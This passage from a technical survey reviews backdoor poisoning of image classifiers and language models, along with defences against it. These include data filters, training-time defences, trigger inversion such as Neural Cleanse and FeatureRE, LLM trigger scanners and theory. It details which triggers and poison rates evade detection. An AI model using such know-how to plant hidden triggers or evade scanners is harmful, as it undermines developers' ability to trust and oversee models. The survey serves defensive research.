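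Poisoned data can also be hard to detect when the trigger is subtle. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clean and poisoned activations separate poorly when the trigger is a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture. Tran's team had removed single-pixel backdoors from the same dataset, so the outcome depends on other details of the attack as well as the size of the trigger.

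Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a more basic objection in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. A network trained on the result tended to classify any picture with an added hat as a cat. Every poisoned picture was a correctly labelled cat, so a detector that flagged them would also have reason to flag genuine photographs of cats in hats.

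An attacker may not need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier classify it as a tennis ball, and antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to these natural backdoors. The separation scores for clean sets of pictures overlapped with the scores for sets that included pictures with triggers, and some clean sets scored higher.

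Khaddaj's team concludes that a trigger can't be told from a natural feature without an assumption about the data or the attack. Other defenders assume that poisoned examples stand apart, that triggers are small, or that poison doesn't help the network with clean inputs. Khaddaj's team assumes instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the network's average performance on examples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ of its training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

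$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A successful backdoor raises $g_\phi$ from a low value to a high one with few examples, so its strength must be large at some point in between. Some natural feature could still be stronger. Khaddaj's team replies that such a feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's, so a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's first. This is a fair justification of the definition, but the model could still be left with the backdoor.

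To measure strength, the team trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much training on each example helped a network classify every other example. They then searched for groups of examples with the strongest effect on one another, and deleted the 10% of examples that appeared most often in these groups. The table shows how accurately retrained networks classified pictures with the trigger, so higher is better. "Self-paced" is inverse self-paced learning, an earlier defence that assumes training on poisoned examples doesn't help a network classify clean ones.

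| Attack and poison rate | No defence | Clustering | Spectral | Self-paced | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels A, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels A, 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Wrong labels B, 1.5% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Wrong labels B, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Right labels, altered pictures, 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
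| Right labels, altered pictures, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Right labels, plain pictures, 5% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| Right labels, plain pictures, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

Activation clustering hardly helped against poisoned examples with wrong labels, which it had detected almost perfectly in its original tests. The spectral method also did worst on these examples, although Khaddaj and colleagues tested their own version of it, which may not match the original. Their strongest-feature method was the most consistent, but self-paced learning beat it on six of the eight attacks. Self-paced learning also lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points for the strongest-feature method.

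The strongest-feature assumption also failed at first on one of the attacks with 5% poison. Each random half of the data contained so many poisoned pictures that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was about zero. The team fixed this by training on 30% of the data instead of half, and deleted 20% of the examples instead of 10%. A defender who doesn't know the poison rate wouldn't know to make either change. Training 100,000 networks is also infeasible for a large language model.

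### Defences that act during training

A defender can also leave the poison in the dataset and change how the model learns from it. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) noticed that networks learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training data poisoned, the loss on poisoned examples fell faster for all nine attacks they plotted, and for six of them it was almost zero after two passes through the data.

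Li's team widens this gap on purpose. For the first 20 of 100 passes, they replace each example's loss $\ell$ with

$$\text{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot \ell$$

where the threshold $\gamma$ is 0.5. While an example's loss is above the threshold, training lowers it as usual. Once it drops below, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. Clean examples hover around the threshold, but the network learns most poisoned ones so readily that their loss stays low anyway. The team then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. In the remaining passes, training lowers the loss on the other 99% and raises it on that 1%, so that the network unlearns the link between trigger and target. Simply deleting the 1% wouldn't be enough, because most of the poison would remain.

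The method cut the average attack success rate from 98% to 8% across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, and from over 99% to 7% or less on traffic signs and a subset of ImageNet. Average clean accuracy fell by 1.6 points on traffic signs and rose slightly on the other two. On datasets with no poison, the method lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 points. It was weakest against triggers that blend into the whole picture, which still worked 16% to 25% of the time, and against one that combines ordinary features, which worked 30% of the time.

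These figures probably overstate the method's benefit a little. Li and colleagues trained the undefended networks without random flips and crops, because these weaken backdoors, but used them with every defence. The comparison with three rival defences is fairer, and anti-backdoor learning had the lowest average attack success rate on all three datasets. The method also exploits the fact that most backdoors have a single target class, but all-to-all backdoors have several.

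For language models, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, add poison of their own. They put four triggers into the instruction-tuning data, each in 1% of the examples and each paired with a string of random words as its payload. They hope that the model will come to treat the attacker's trigger and theirs as the same kind of thing. Afterwards they fine-tune the model on 128 clean examples with the loss

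$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(x,y) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x_d)}{\pi(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on a request $x$ with a good answer $y$. In the second term, $x_d$ is the same request with one of the defender's triggers added, and $y_d$ is the random words. The loss therefore falls as the model becomes more likely to give the good answer despite the trigger.

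The attacker poisoned 20% of the data to make the model insult the user or refuse to answer. Without the defence, the attack succeeded between 36% and 96% of the time across four kinds of trigger and two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. The defence cut the success rate to at most 3.7%, while fine-tuning on the 128 clean examples alone left it as high as 95%. Unlike the dummy-backdoor defence, this one worked without a payload that resembled the attacker's, possibly because the model learned both sets of triggers in the same training run.

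The defended models were less useful, however. Qwen3-8B followed 90% of ordinary instructions when trained on clean data, and between 77% and 89% after the attack and defence. The defence also depends on the number of triggers. In a smaller model with the insulting payload, four defensive triggers cut the attack success rate to 0.5% or less, but with six it was between 39% and 97%. Kim and Lee suggest that too many triggers teach the model to respond specially to anything odd. A defender who can't test for the unknown backdoor has no obvious way to find the right number. In the comparison of trigger numbers, the clean accuracies for two different attacks are identical at all four settings, which may be a copying error.

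### Filtering fine-tuning data

Some recent filters find nearly all the poison in the fine-tuning sets their inventors tested them on. *GradSentry* (2026), which examines the change each example would make to a language model's weights, reports catching every poisoned example in all its tests. Another filter, CUBE, also caught most of the poison but removed so much clean data that the model's accuracy fell. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for multimodal data, found 98.4% of the poison on average across 19 poisoned datasets and wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean examples. Three older filters found between 7% and 47% of the poison on average.

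Filters that look for strange or low-quality text do much worse when the poisoned examples are well written. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones from a set of maths problems. Most configurations of three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge found none of the poisoned examples.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that removes text with high perplexity. At a false-positive rate of up to 5%, it caught 2.8% of the poison on one task and none on two others, because the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. Another filter removed examples that had a high loss after two rounds of fine-tuning. Its AUROC was 0.029 on one task and 0.000 on the other two, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

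An AUROC of zero means that every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one, so reversing the ranking would have separated them perfectly. Li's team exploits this pattern in image classifiers. The result is promising for low-loss filters, but the test used equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples. A real dataset contains far more clean text, including stock phrases and repeated formats that a model also learns quickly.

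### Web-scale pretraining

Spectral signatures and activation clustering are hard to apply to pretraining because web text has no classes to search one by one, and the defender would have to pretrain a model to get the activations, then pretrain another on the cleaned data. The poisoned share is also tiny, at 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model that Souly's team backdoored with 250 documents. If the whole corpus counted as one class, Tran's condition would require the two averages to be about $1{,}900\sigma$ apart.

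Developers filter web text mainly for quality. A typical pipeline extracts the main text of each page, checks the language, applies rules about things like word length and symbols, and removes near-duplicates. Some pipelines add a classifier trained to recognise good writing. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt four public pipelines and ran three published poisoning attacks through them, pairing each poisoned example with its clean original. The survival rates of poisoned and clean examples never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some cases the poisoned examples survived at a higher rate.

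The same study examined Poison Fountain, a public service that feeds faulty text and code to web crawlers. Its output has no trigger, so this is indiscriminate poisoning, but it tests whether the filters catch faulty data. People found errors in about two thirds of the code samples they checked, yet 93.6% of the code passed the filtering pipeline for StarCoder2, a code model, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code.

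For text, the pipeline behind FineWeb, a large public training set, let through 13.0% of Poison Fountain's output but only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation. Most rejections came from a rule that most words must contain a letter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the pipelines reject this text because it is formatted like documentation, not because it is wrong.

Deduplication removes poison only if the attacker repeats it. One crawler trap reused a small stock of pages, so its 179 archived copies contained only 55 distinct documents. Two other tools generated fresh text, and deduplication would have removed only 16 of their 525 archived pages. Graf and colleagues found that a deduplication filter did not change how many of their simulated web comments survived. The poison also made little difference to whether pages passed the other filters, which let through 5.5% of pages with a poisoned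 comment and 7.2% of the same kind of page with its natural comments.

Crude poison is easier to stop. An off-the-shelf quality classifier marked every poisoned document in *Winter Soldier* (2025) as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to disguise them. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf's tests, rewriting removed the poison meant to make a model produce gibberish, but about two thirds of the false claims meant to change its beliefs survived. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the more effective of the two kinds of poison was ordinary-looking documents that state a rule in prose. A filter for fake conversations would miss them, and rewriting might well preserve the rule.

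A filter as good as *TraceGuard* would help if it worked on web text, but nobody has shown that it does. It would miss about four out of 250 poisoned documents, far fewer than it took to backdoor Souly's models. In a corpus of 100 million documents, it would also discard 5.4 million clean ones. A developer could do without that much text but couldn't afford to have people check it, and the lost text might mostly be on unusual subjects or in unusual styles. An attacker who expected the filter could try to compensate by planting about 60 times as many documents.

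Since content is such a poor guide, some researchers recommend checking where data comes from. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, calls for organisations to track the provenance of their data, validate it continuously and verify the integrity of what they download. Integrity checks like those Carlini's team recommended won't catch a file that an attacker poisoned before anyone listed it. Zhang and colleagues suggest using public announcements as a warning, because all three sources of faulty text they found in the Common Crawl archive had been openly discussed on Reddit, but a secret attacker would make no such announcement. Blocking suspicious sites also does little against poisoned comments, which can appear on trustworthy sites, so a developer would need to record who wrote each part of a page as well as which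 site it came from.

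## Finding and repairing a backdoor in a finished model

Someone who downloads a model, or pays an outside firm to train one, usually has no training data to screen. They have the weights, and perhaps some clean examples of their own. They can still try trigger inversion, a search for an input pattern that acts as a trigger in the suspect model. If adding a small pattern to any input makes the model give the same answer, the model probably has a backdoor, and the defender can use the pattern to repair it.

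### Neural Cleanse

Many inversion methods for image classifiers build on *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which exploits a side effect of single-target backdoors. A patch that makes a clean classifier label every picture as a "5" has to cover a large area. If a classifier has been backdoored to output "5", the trigger is enough, so the smallest patch that works is no bigger than the trigger.

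The method takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest patch. A patch consists of a pattern $\Delta$, which sets its colours, and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly it covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Pasting it onto a picture $x$ gives

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. For a class $y_t$ and a set $X$ of clean pictures, the program looks for

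$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_{x\in X} \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

Here $f$ is the classifier. The loss $\ell$ is high when a patched picture doesn't get the label $y_t$, and $\|m\|_1$, the sum of the mask's values, measures the size of the patch. The program adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes, so that more than 99% of the patched pictures get the label $y_t$.

A classifier with $K$ classes yields $K$ patches, of sizes $s_1,\dots,s_K$. To decide whether one of them is abnormally small, Neural Cleanse calculates an anomaly index:

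$$\text{index}_k = \frac{|s_k - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot \text{median}_j\,|s_j - \text{median}(s)|}$$

The denominator measures how widely the sizes vary, and a few extreme values hardly affect it. The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its patch is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

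The team tested six backdoored classifiers. Four had *BadNets*-style backdoors triggered by a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face recognisers that another team had backdoored with a trigger designed to excite particular neurons. The index was above 3 in all six and below 2 in their clean counterparts. Two of the six came from the same clean model, so the test covered only five clean models, too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably.

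Neural Cleanse also identified the attacker's class every time, but in a face recogniser with 1,283 classes it flagged 23 others. If patch sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 classes would fall below the cut-off by chance even in a clean model. None did in the clean version of that recogniser, so a bell curve describes these sizes poorly, and the experiments are a better guide to the rule's reliability than the statistics behind it.

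The patches recovered for the *BadNets* backdoors were in the same place as the real triggers and somewhat smaller. The patches recovered for the two neuron-targeted backdoors were in a different part of the picture from the real triggers and between a sixth and an eleventh of their size. These networks had learned to respond to more than the planted trigger, as had Gaperon, which responds to its trigger words even when they are in the wrong order.

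### Repairing the model with the recovered trigger

A defender can use the recovered trigger to filter inputs while the model is in use. Wang, Yao and colleagues found the neurons that the trigger activates most strongly and rejected any picture that activated them above a threshold. When they set the threshold to reject 5% of clean pictures, the filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered pictures for each of the four *BadNets* backdoors, but 4% and 29% for the two neuron-targeted ones.

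Unlearning changes the model itself. The team took a tenth of the original training pictures, or all of them for the smallest dataset, and pasted the recovered trigger onto a fifth of that sample, keeping the correct labels. They then trained the model on the whole sample for one pass. The table shows attack success rates with the attacker's real trigger.

| Backdoored model | Before | Unlearning with recovered trigger | Same training without trigger |
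|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9% | 0.6% | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% | 0.1% | 95.7% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.2% | 6.7% | 95.1% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.0% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| Faces, neuron-targeted square | 99.9% | 3.7% | 10.9% |
| Faces, neuron-targeted watermark | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points and rose in four of the six models. A defender without the training data would have to collect similar pictures, which might work less well.

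### Pruning neurons that clean inputs leave idle

Fine-Pruning, a 2018 method by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, tries to remove a backdoor without recovering its trigger. It deletes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, which should remove the trigger detector if the detector has its own neurons, as Gu's team thought. Pruning alone had mixed results in Liu's tests, so Fine-Pruning also retrains the remaining network on clean examples.

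The two steps compensate for each other's weaknesses. Suppose a neuron has activation $a$ and passes it on through a weight $w$ to a sum $s$ in the next layer. Training changes $w$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = a\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s}$$

If the neuron is idle on every clean example, $a$ is zero and retraining on clean data never changes $w$. This may be why training on clean pictures barely weakened the *BadNets* backdoors in the table above, though a single pass may also have been too little training. Pruning deletes such neurons, and retraining can change the weights of any backdoor neurons that clean inputs also activate. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, describe the combination as more reliable against attacks designed to evade pruning, but with some loss of clean accuracy. Wang, Yao and colleagues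 found that accuracy dropped rapidly when they applied Fine-Pruning to their traffic-sign classifier.

They also tried pruning the neurons that the recovered trigger activates most relative to clean pictures. In the second-to-last layer, the top 1% of neurons were enough to run the backdoor with all the others switched off. Yet in the traffic-sign classifier they had to remove about 30% to stop it, evidently because the detector's signal can also pass through other neurons. Removing that many lowered accuracy by 5 points.

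Pruning worked better in the last convolutional layer. Removing at most 8% of its neurons cut the attack success rate below 1% for all four *BadNets* backdoors and lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.8 points. Liu's team had deleted more than two thirds of a layer, so this result is much better evidence that poisoned training tends to produce neurons dedicated to detecting the trigger.

The same approach failed on a neuron-targeted backdoor. After the team pruned 30% of the neurons, the recovered trigger worked only 10% of the time, but the attacker's real trigger still worked 87% of the time. The neurons that the two triggers activated most strongly overlapped little, with a Jaccard index of 0.10, compared with 0.58 to 0.89 for the *BadNets* backdoors. A defender who finds a pattern that sets off a backdoor may therefore still miss some of the neurons involved.

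### Triggers that defeat the search for a small patch

Neural Cleanse misses large triggers because the patches it reconstructs for them are no longer unusually small. In the traffic-sign classifier, it failed to detect square triggers covering more than about 19% of the image. Patches for clean classes are larger when the model must distinguish 1,283 faces, and there the method detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image.

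An attacker can also plant a separate backdoor for each of many classes. Small patches are then no longer unusual, and the outlier rule stopped working when more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had backdoors, although the search still recovered the triggers. When all 43 classes had backdoors, unlearning every recovered trigger cut the average attack success rate to 2.8%. If several triggers lead to the same class, each search finds only one, but three rounds of searching and unlearning were enough to handle nine.

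Some backdoors affect only pictures from one class. Others, such as the all-to-all attack, send pictures from each class to a different class. In both cases, no single small patch sends every picture to one class, so the defender has to search each pair of classes separately. This worked for a backdoor between two digits. But the recogniser of 1,283 faces has about 1.6 million pairs, and at the 14.6 seconds the team needed for each class, searching them all would take around nine months on one graphics card. The team suggests that testing classes in groups could greatly reduce the time, but didn't evaluate this.

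Triggers that aren't patches are a more basic problem. Slightly warping the picture or applying a colour filter changes nearly every pixel, so a mask that reproduced the trigger would have to cover the whole picture.

### Searching among activations

FeatureRE, which Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) presented in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, looks for a small pattern in the activations instead of the pixels. A trigger has to work whatever else is in the picture, so the team expected triggered pictures to produce nearly the same values in a few neurons.

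The method splits the classifier after its last convolutional layer into an early part $A$ and a late part $B$. It trains a small network $F$ that alters pictures, and at the same time searches for a mask $m$ over the activations:

$$\min_{F,m}\; \mathcal{L}\Big(B\big((1-m)\odot a + m\odot t\big),\, y_t\Big)$$

Here $a$ stands for the activations on a clean picture, and $t$ for the average activations that altered pictures produce under the mask. The altered pictures must resemble the originals and produce nearly the same values as one another under the mask, which may cover only about 5% of the activations. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if replacing the masked activations with $t$ gives the label $y_t$ more than 80% of the time.

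The next table shows how accurately each method told 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks from 20 clean ones. Guessing would give 50%. The middle column shows the best of four earlier inversion methods, which didn't include Neural Cleanse.

| Trigger | Best earlier method | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 100% | 98% |
| Colour filter | 83% | 93% |
| Warping | 78% | 93% |
| Different pattern for each picture | 58% | 95% |

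FeatureRE also found nine of ten all-to-all backdoors by searching pairs of classes. To repair a network, it reverses the sign of the masked activations. In five tests, this cut the average attack success rate from 97% to 0.3% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The backdoors in these networks therefore depended on a small set of activations.

The defender needs about ten clean pictures per class, and accuracy dropped considerably with fewer. An attacker who controls training can also mix the trigger's activations with ordinary ones. Wang, Mei and colleagues tried this against their own method, and the method's accuracy fell from 98% to 65%. The attack also lowered the network's clean accuracy from 94% to 87%, and it required changing the loss function, which an attacker who controls only the training data can't do.

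### Learning from thousands of other models

Kolouri and colleagues treated detection as a classification problem in which each example is a whole network. For each of four image datasets they trained about 2,000 networks, half of them with backdoors. They then optimised a few artificial pictures $z_1,\dots,z_M$, called litmus patterns, together with a classifier $h$ that reads the networks' responses to them:

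$$\min_{z,h}\; \sum_{n} \mathcal{L}\Big(h\big(f_n(z_1),\dots,f_n(z_M)\big),\, c_n\Big) + \lambda\sum_{m} R(z_m)$$

Here $f_n$ is the $n$-th network, $c_n$ indicates whether it has a backdoor, and $R$ keeps the patterns smooth. To check a new network, the defender only has to run it on the patterns and pass its outputs to $h$, without needing clean pictures or searching each class.

The detector's AUROC on networks with triggers not used in its training was close to 1 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.96 for traffic signs and 0.94 for Tiny-ImageNet. But the new triggers were small patches the same size as the old ones. When Wang, Mei and colleagues tested litmus patterns on warping triggers, the method found one of 20 backdoored networks, while FeatureRE found 17. A defender has to guess what kinds of backdoor to include in the training collection, and building a comparable collection of large language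 models would be far too expensive.

### Why text is harder to search

Neural Cleanse changes a patch a little at a time and checks whether the target class becomes more likely. A program can't adjust text this way because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. It also can't try every string, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion strings of three tokens, and each further token multiplies that number by 32,000.

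A classifier has a fixed list of classes, so a defender can check each one and look for an outlier among the patch sizes. A defender can't do this for a language model, because the payload could be any sentence or a general tendency, such as writing insecure code.

Some strings change a model's behaviour even when it has no backdoor. An instruction to answer in French makes such a model write French, and adversarial suffixes can make it comply with harmful requests. Finding a string that produces the suspected payload therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

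### Reconstructing triggers from leaked training data

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) avoid most of this search by extracting poisoned training examples from the model itself. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. It then collects the character strings that recur in the outputs and breaks them into candidate triggers.

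The scanner scores each candidate $x$ by placing it before a few ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the three terms, and a real trigger should make all three low. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, and it drops if the trigger leads to a fixed reply. $L_{\text{div}}$ is the log-probability of the model's normal reply when the candidate is present. The scanner then tests the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's output enough.

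The trigger's signal has to reach the answer through attention, and the attention term doesn't rule this out. The team's measurements average over all the heads in several middle layers, so a few heads or earlier layers could still carry the signal, as early layers do in Gaperon.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models backdoored to output a fixed hostile sentence, and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. In the five fixed-sentence failures, it either didn't isolate the trigger from the leaked text or didn't rank it in the top ten. It raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models in the fixed-sentence test, but a scanner that falsely flags 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. The exact rate matters because a public repository holds many thousands of models.

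Two other scanners did worse than Microsoft's on the same models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct a fixed payload instead of the trigger, had detection rates of 43% to 92% on three families of models, compared with 67% to 100% for Microsoft's scanner. The comparison may not be exact, because BAIT's rates correspond to groups of 7 and 13 models, while the paper lists groups of 6 and 12. ICLScan, which must be given the payload, found between none and two thirds of the backdoors, depending on the family.

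The scanner works partly because backdoored models respond to inexact versions of their triggers. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so a scanner often doesn't have to find the whole trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger made backdoored models give harmful answers. An attacker could try to train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

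The tests also favoured the method. All 39 fixed-sentence models that the team trained had the same trigger, a string whose unusual punctuation stands out in leaked text. All the backdoors came from fine-tuning, and a model may be less likely to reproduce a few hundred poisoned documents from its pretraining. When the payload is insecure code, the final step uses a code-analysis tool to count security holes, so it helps only a defender who has thought of that payload. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the payload is a fixed reply, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

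### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests a defender who knows which payload to worry about but not the trigger. The defender has the model's weights, but no training data and no clean version. The benchmark has about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Their payloads are complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, writing negatively in general, and writing negatively about one person.

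Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger. They found adversarial suffixes that produced the same behaviour in a different way. A much simpler method tried about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger on 150 prompts each, then ranked them by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

That second result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers included the real trigger among the candidates. A defender could be sure of including a one-token trigger by testing the whole vocabulary, but these models have vocabularies several times larger than 24,000 tokens, and testing 24,000 candidates already takes 3.6 million responses. To include a trigger of several tokens, the defender would have to guess the phrase.

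Even a top rank can be meaningless. In one 4-billion-weight model meant to classify requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens also changed the label. In a test of harmful compliance using the same base model, 344 other candidates did better than the real trigger. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model is suspicious if almost any string can derail it. This is at least a reason not to use the model, though careless fine-tuning could also cause the problem.

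To separate planted triggers from other strings that also trigger the behaviour, the team measured how much small changes to the input affect the weights' influence on a behaviour such as refusal. Planted triggers tended to reduce this sensitivity more than other strings did. Keeping only candidates that reduced it to 80% or less of its normal value removed most of the false ones. But the paper's methods section sets the cut-off at 70%, so the 80% figure needs testing on new models. Some backdoors also shifted scores on a truthfulness test by up to 10 points, but the team measured those shifts against matching clean models, which this defender doesn't have.

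The same study tested whether backdoors in language models occupy separate parts that pruning could remove. Removing half of the attention heads cut compliance with harmful requests from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the MLP layers cut it to 7%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but compliance may have fallen because the damaged models were less able to write useful harmful answers. For the negative-sentiment backdoor, the success rate rose to between 61% and 81% after 90% pruning, when MMLU scores had fallen to chance, probably because the judge counted broken text as negative. Neither result is strong evidence about where the backdoor is.

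### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't find the trigger may still try to remove the backdoor. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) trains the suspect model on clean quiz questions and extra science questions, then makes it unlearn the science questions. In three models, the attack success rate fell from at least 93% to below 1%. The results were similar whether the trigger was a misspelling, a repeated word, a phrase or a pattern.

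Iwahana's dummy backdoors failed to remove an unknown backdoor with a different payload, so it would be surprising if unlearning harmless questions were enough to remove one. Rachapudi and colleagues don't report the effect of training on the clean questions alone, and those questions came from the same collection as the clean data used to plant the backdoor. Ordinary retraining might therefore account for much of the improvement. The paper also gives different model sizes in its text and its results.

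The evidence for detection is even weaker. To detect a backdoored model, BackFlush relies on the claim that such a model learns a new backdoor more easily than a clean one does. The evidence for this is a set of loss curves for one model with a billion weights, without any error rates, and the test needs a clean model for comparison. Until someone repeats the work with the missing controls, BackFlush isn't good evidence that a defender can remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger or payload.

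### Triggers without a fixed form

Current methods are good at finding small patch triggers in image classifiers, and FeatureRE extends this to warping and colour filters. In language models, current methods can find some single tokens and short fixed phrases, especially when the payload is a fixed reply. They are much worse at finding triggers that depend on what a text means.

*ToxScreen* includes a backdoor whose training examples referred to one politician in various ways. In an 8-billion-weight model, the names of two other American presidents also triggered it up to 97% of the time. A search could therefore reveal the general subject of the trigger, but not which person the attacker chose. When the payload was negative writing about a particular person, any mention of that person triggered it. Hughes and colleagues consider this their hardest backdoor to detect, because a defender who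 doesn't already suspect that person has no unusual string to look for. They also planted backdoors triggered by a style of slang, but leave open how to recover a trigger that a few tokens can't describe.

Leaked training data may not help much either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 texts from a model whose backdoor trigger was a user's obsession with a series of novels. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. This tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner but not the full scanner, which varies its sampling settings much more.

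Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to its trigger. They searched for directions that, when added to a model's activations, make it produce the payload, then compared these with SAE features to work out what the trigger means. The method recovered the triggers of simple backdoors built for the purpose, but failed in more realistic settings.

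## What theory says can be learned and can be found

Experiments can't show whether a better search would find the triggers that current methods miss, so theorists have tried to answer such questions with proofs. They replace real networks with precisely defined classes of functions, then work out what a model can learn from poisoned data and what a defender can find. Each proof assumes a particular kind of attacker, who may control the training run or only supply data.

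### Room for a second rule

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, study an attacker who can tamper only with the training data. The learner chooses from a class $\mathcal{H}$ of functions that label each input +1 or −1. Ordinary inputs come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and one function in the class, $h^*$, labels them all correctly. The attacker takes inputs from one category, adds a trigger that doesn't change their correct label, and puts them in the training set with the wrong label. The learner then picks any function in $\mathcal{H}$ that fits every training example.

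The attack can work only if $\mathcal{H}$ contains a function that agrees with $h^*$ on ordinary inputs and with the attacker on triggered ones. Memorisation capacity measures how much room the class has for such additions. It is the largest number $k$ of separate sets of inputs $X_1,\dots,X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_k$, some function $\hat h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

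$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1$$

The sets must therefore have probability zero under $\mathcal{D}$. Memorisation capacity can't exceed the VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class's functions can label in every possible way.

To apply this to backdoors, Manoj and Blum count only sets that a permitted trigger can produce. They prove that an attack exists if the capacity is at least 1, and that none exists if it is 0. When an attack exists, the number of poisoned examples that suffices is of the order of

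$$m \approx \frac{\text{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs that may escape the payload and $\delta$ is the chance that the attack fails. The number of clean examples doesn't appear. This fits the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly's team measured four years later, but the formula couldn't have predicted their 250, because the VC dimension of a language model is enormous.

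One of the paper's examples shows where the spare room comes from. Suppose that inputs have $d$ coordinates but ordinary data varies in only $s$ independent directions. The pictures of digits that Gu's team used are like this, because one corner is always dark. A linear classifier labels $x$ by the sign of $w^*\cdot x$. Let the trigger add a vector $\eta$ at right angles to all ordinary data and to $w^*$, and let $t$ be the attacker's label. The classifier with weights $w = w^* + tc\,\eta$ gives

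$$w\cdot x = w^*\cdot x, \qquad w\cdot(x+\eta) = w^*\cdot x + tc\,\|\eta\|^2$$

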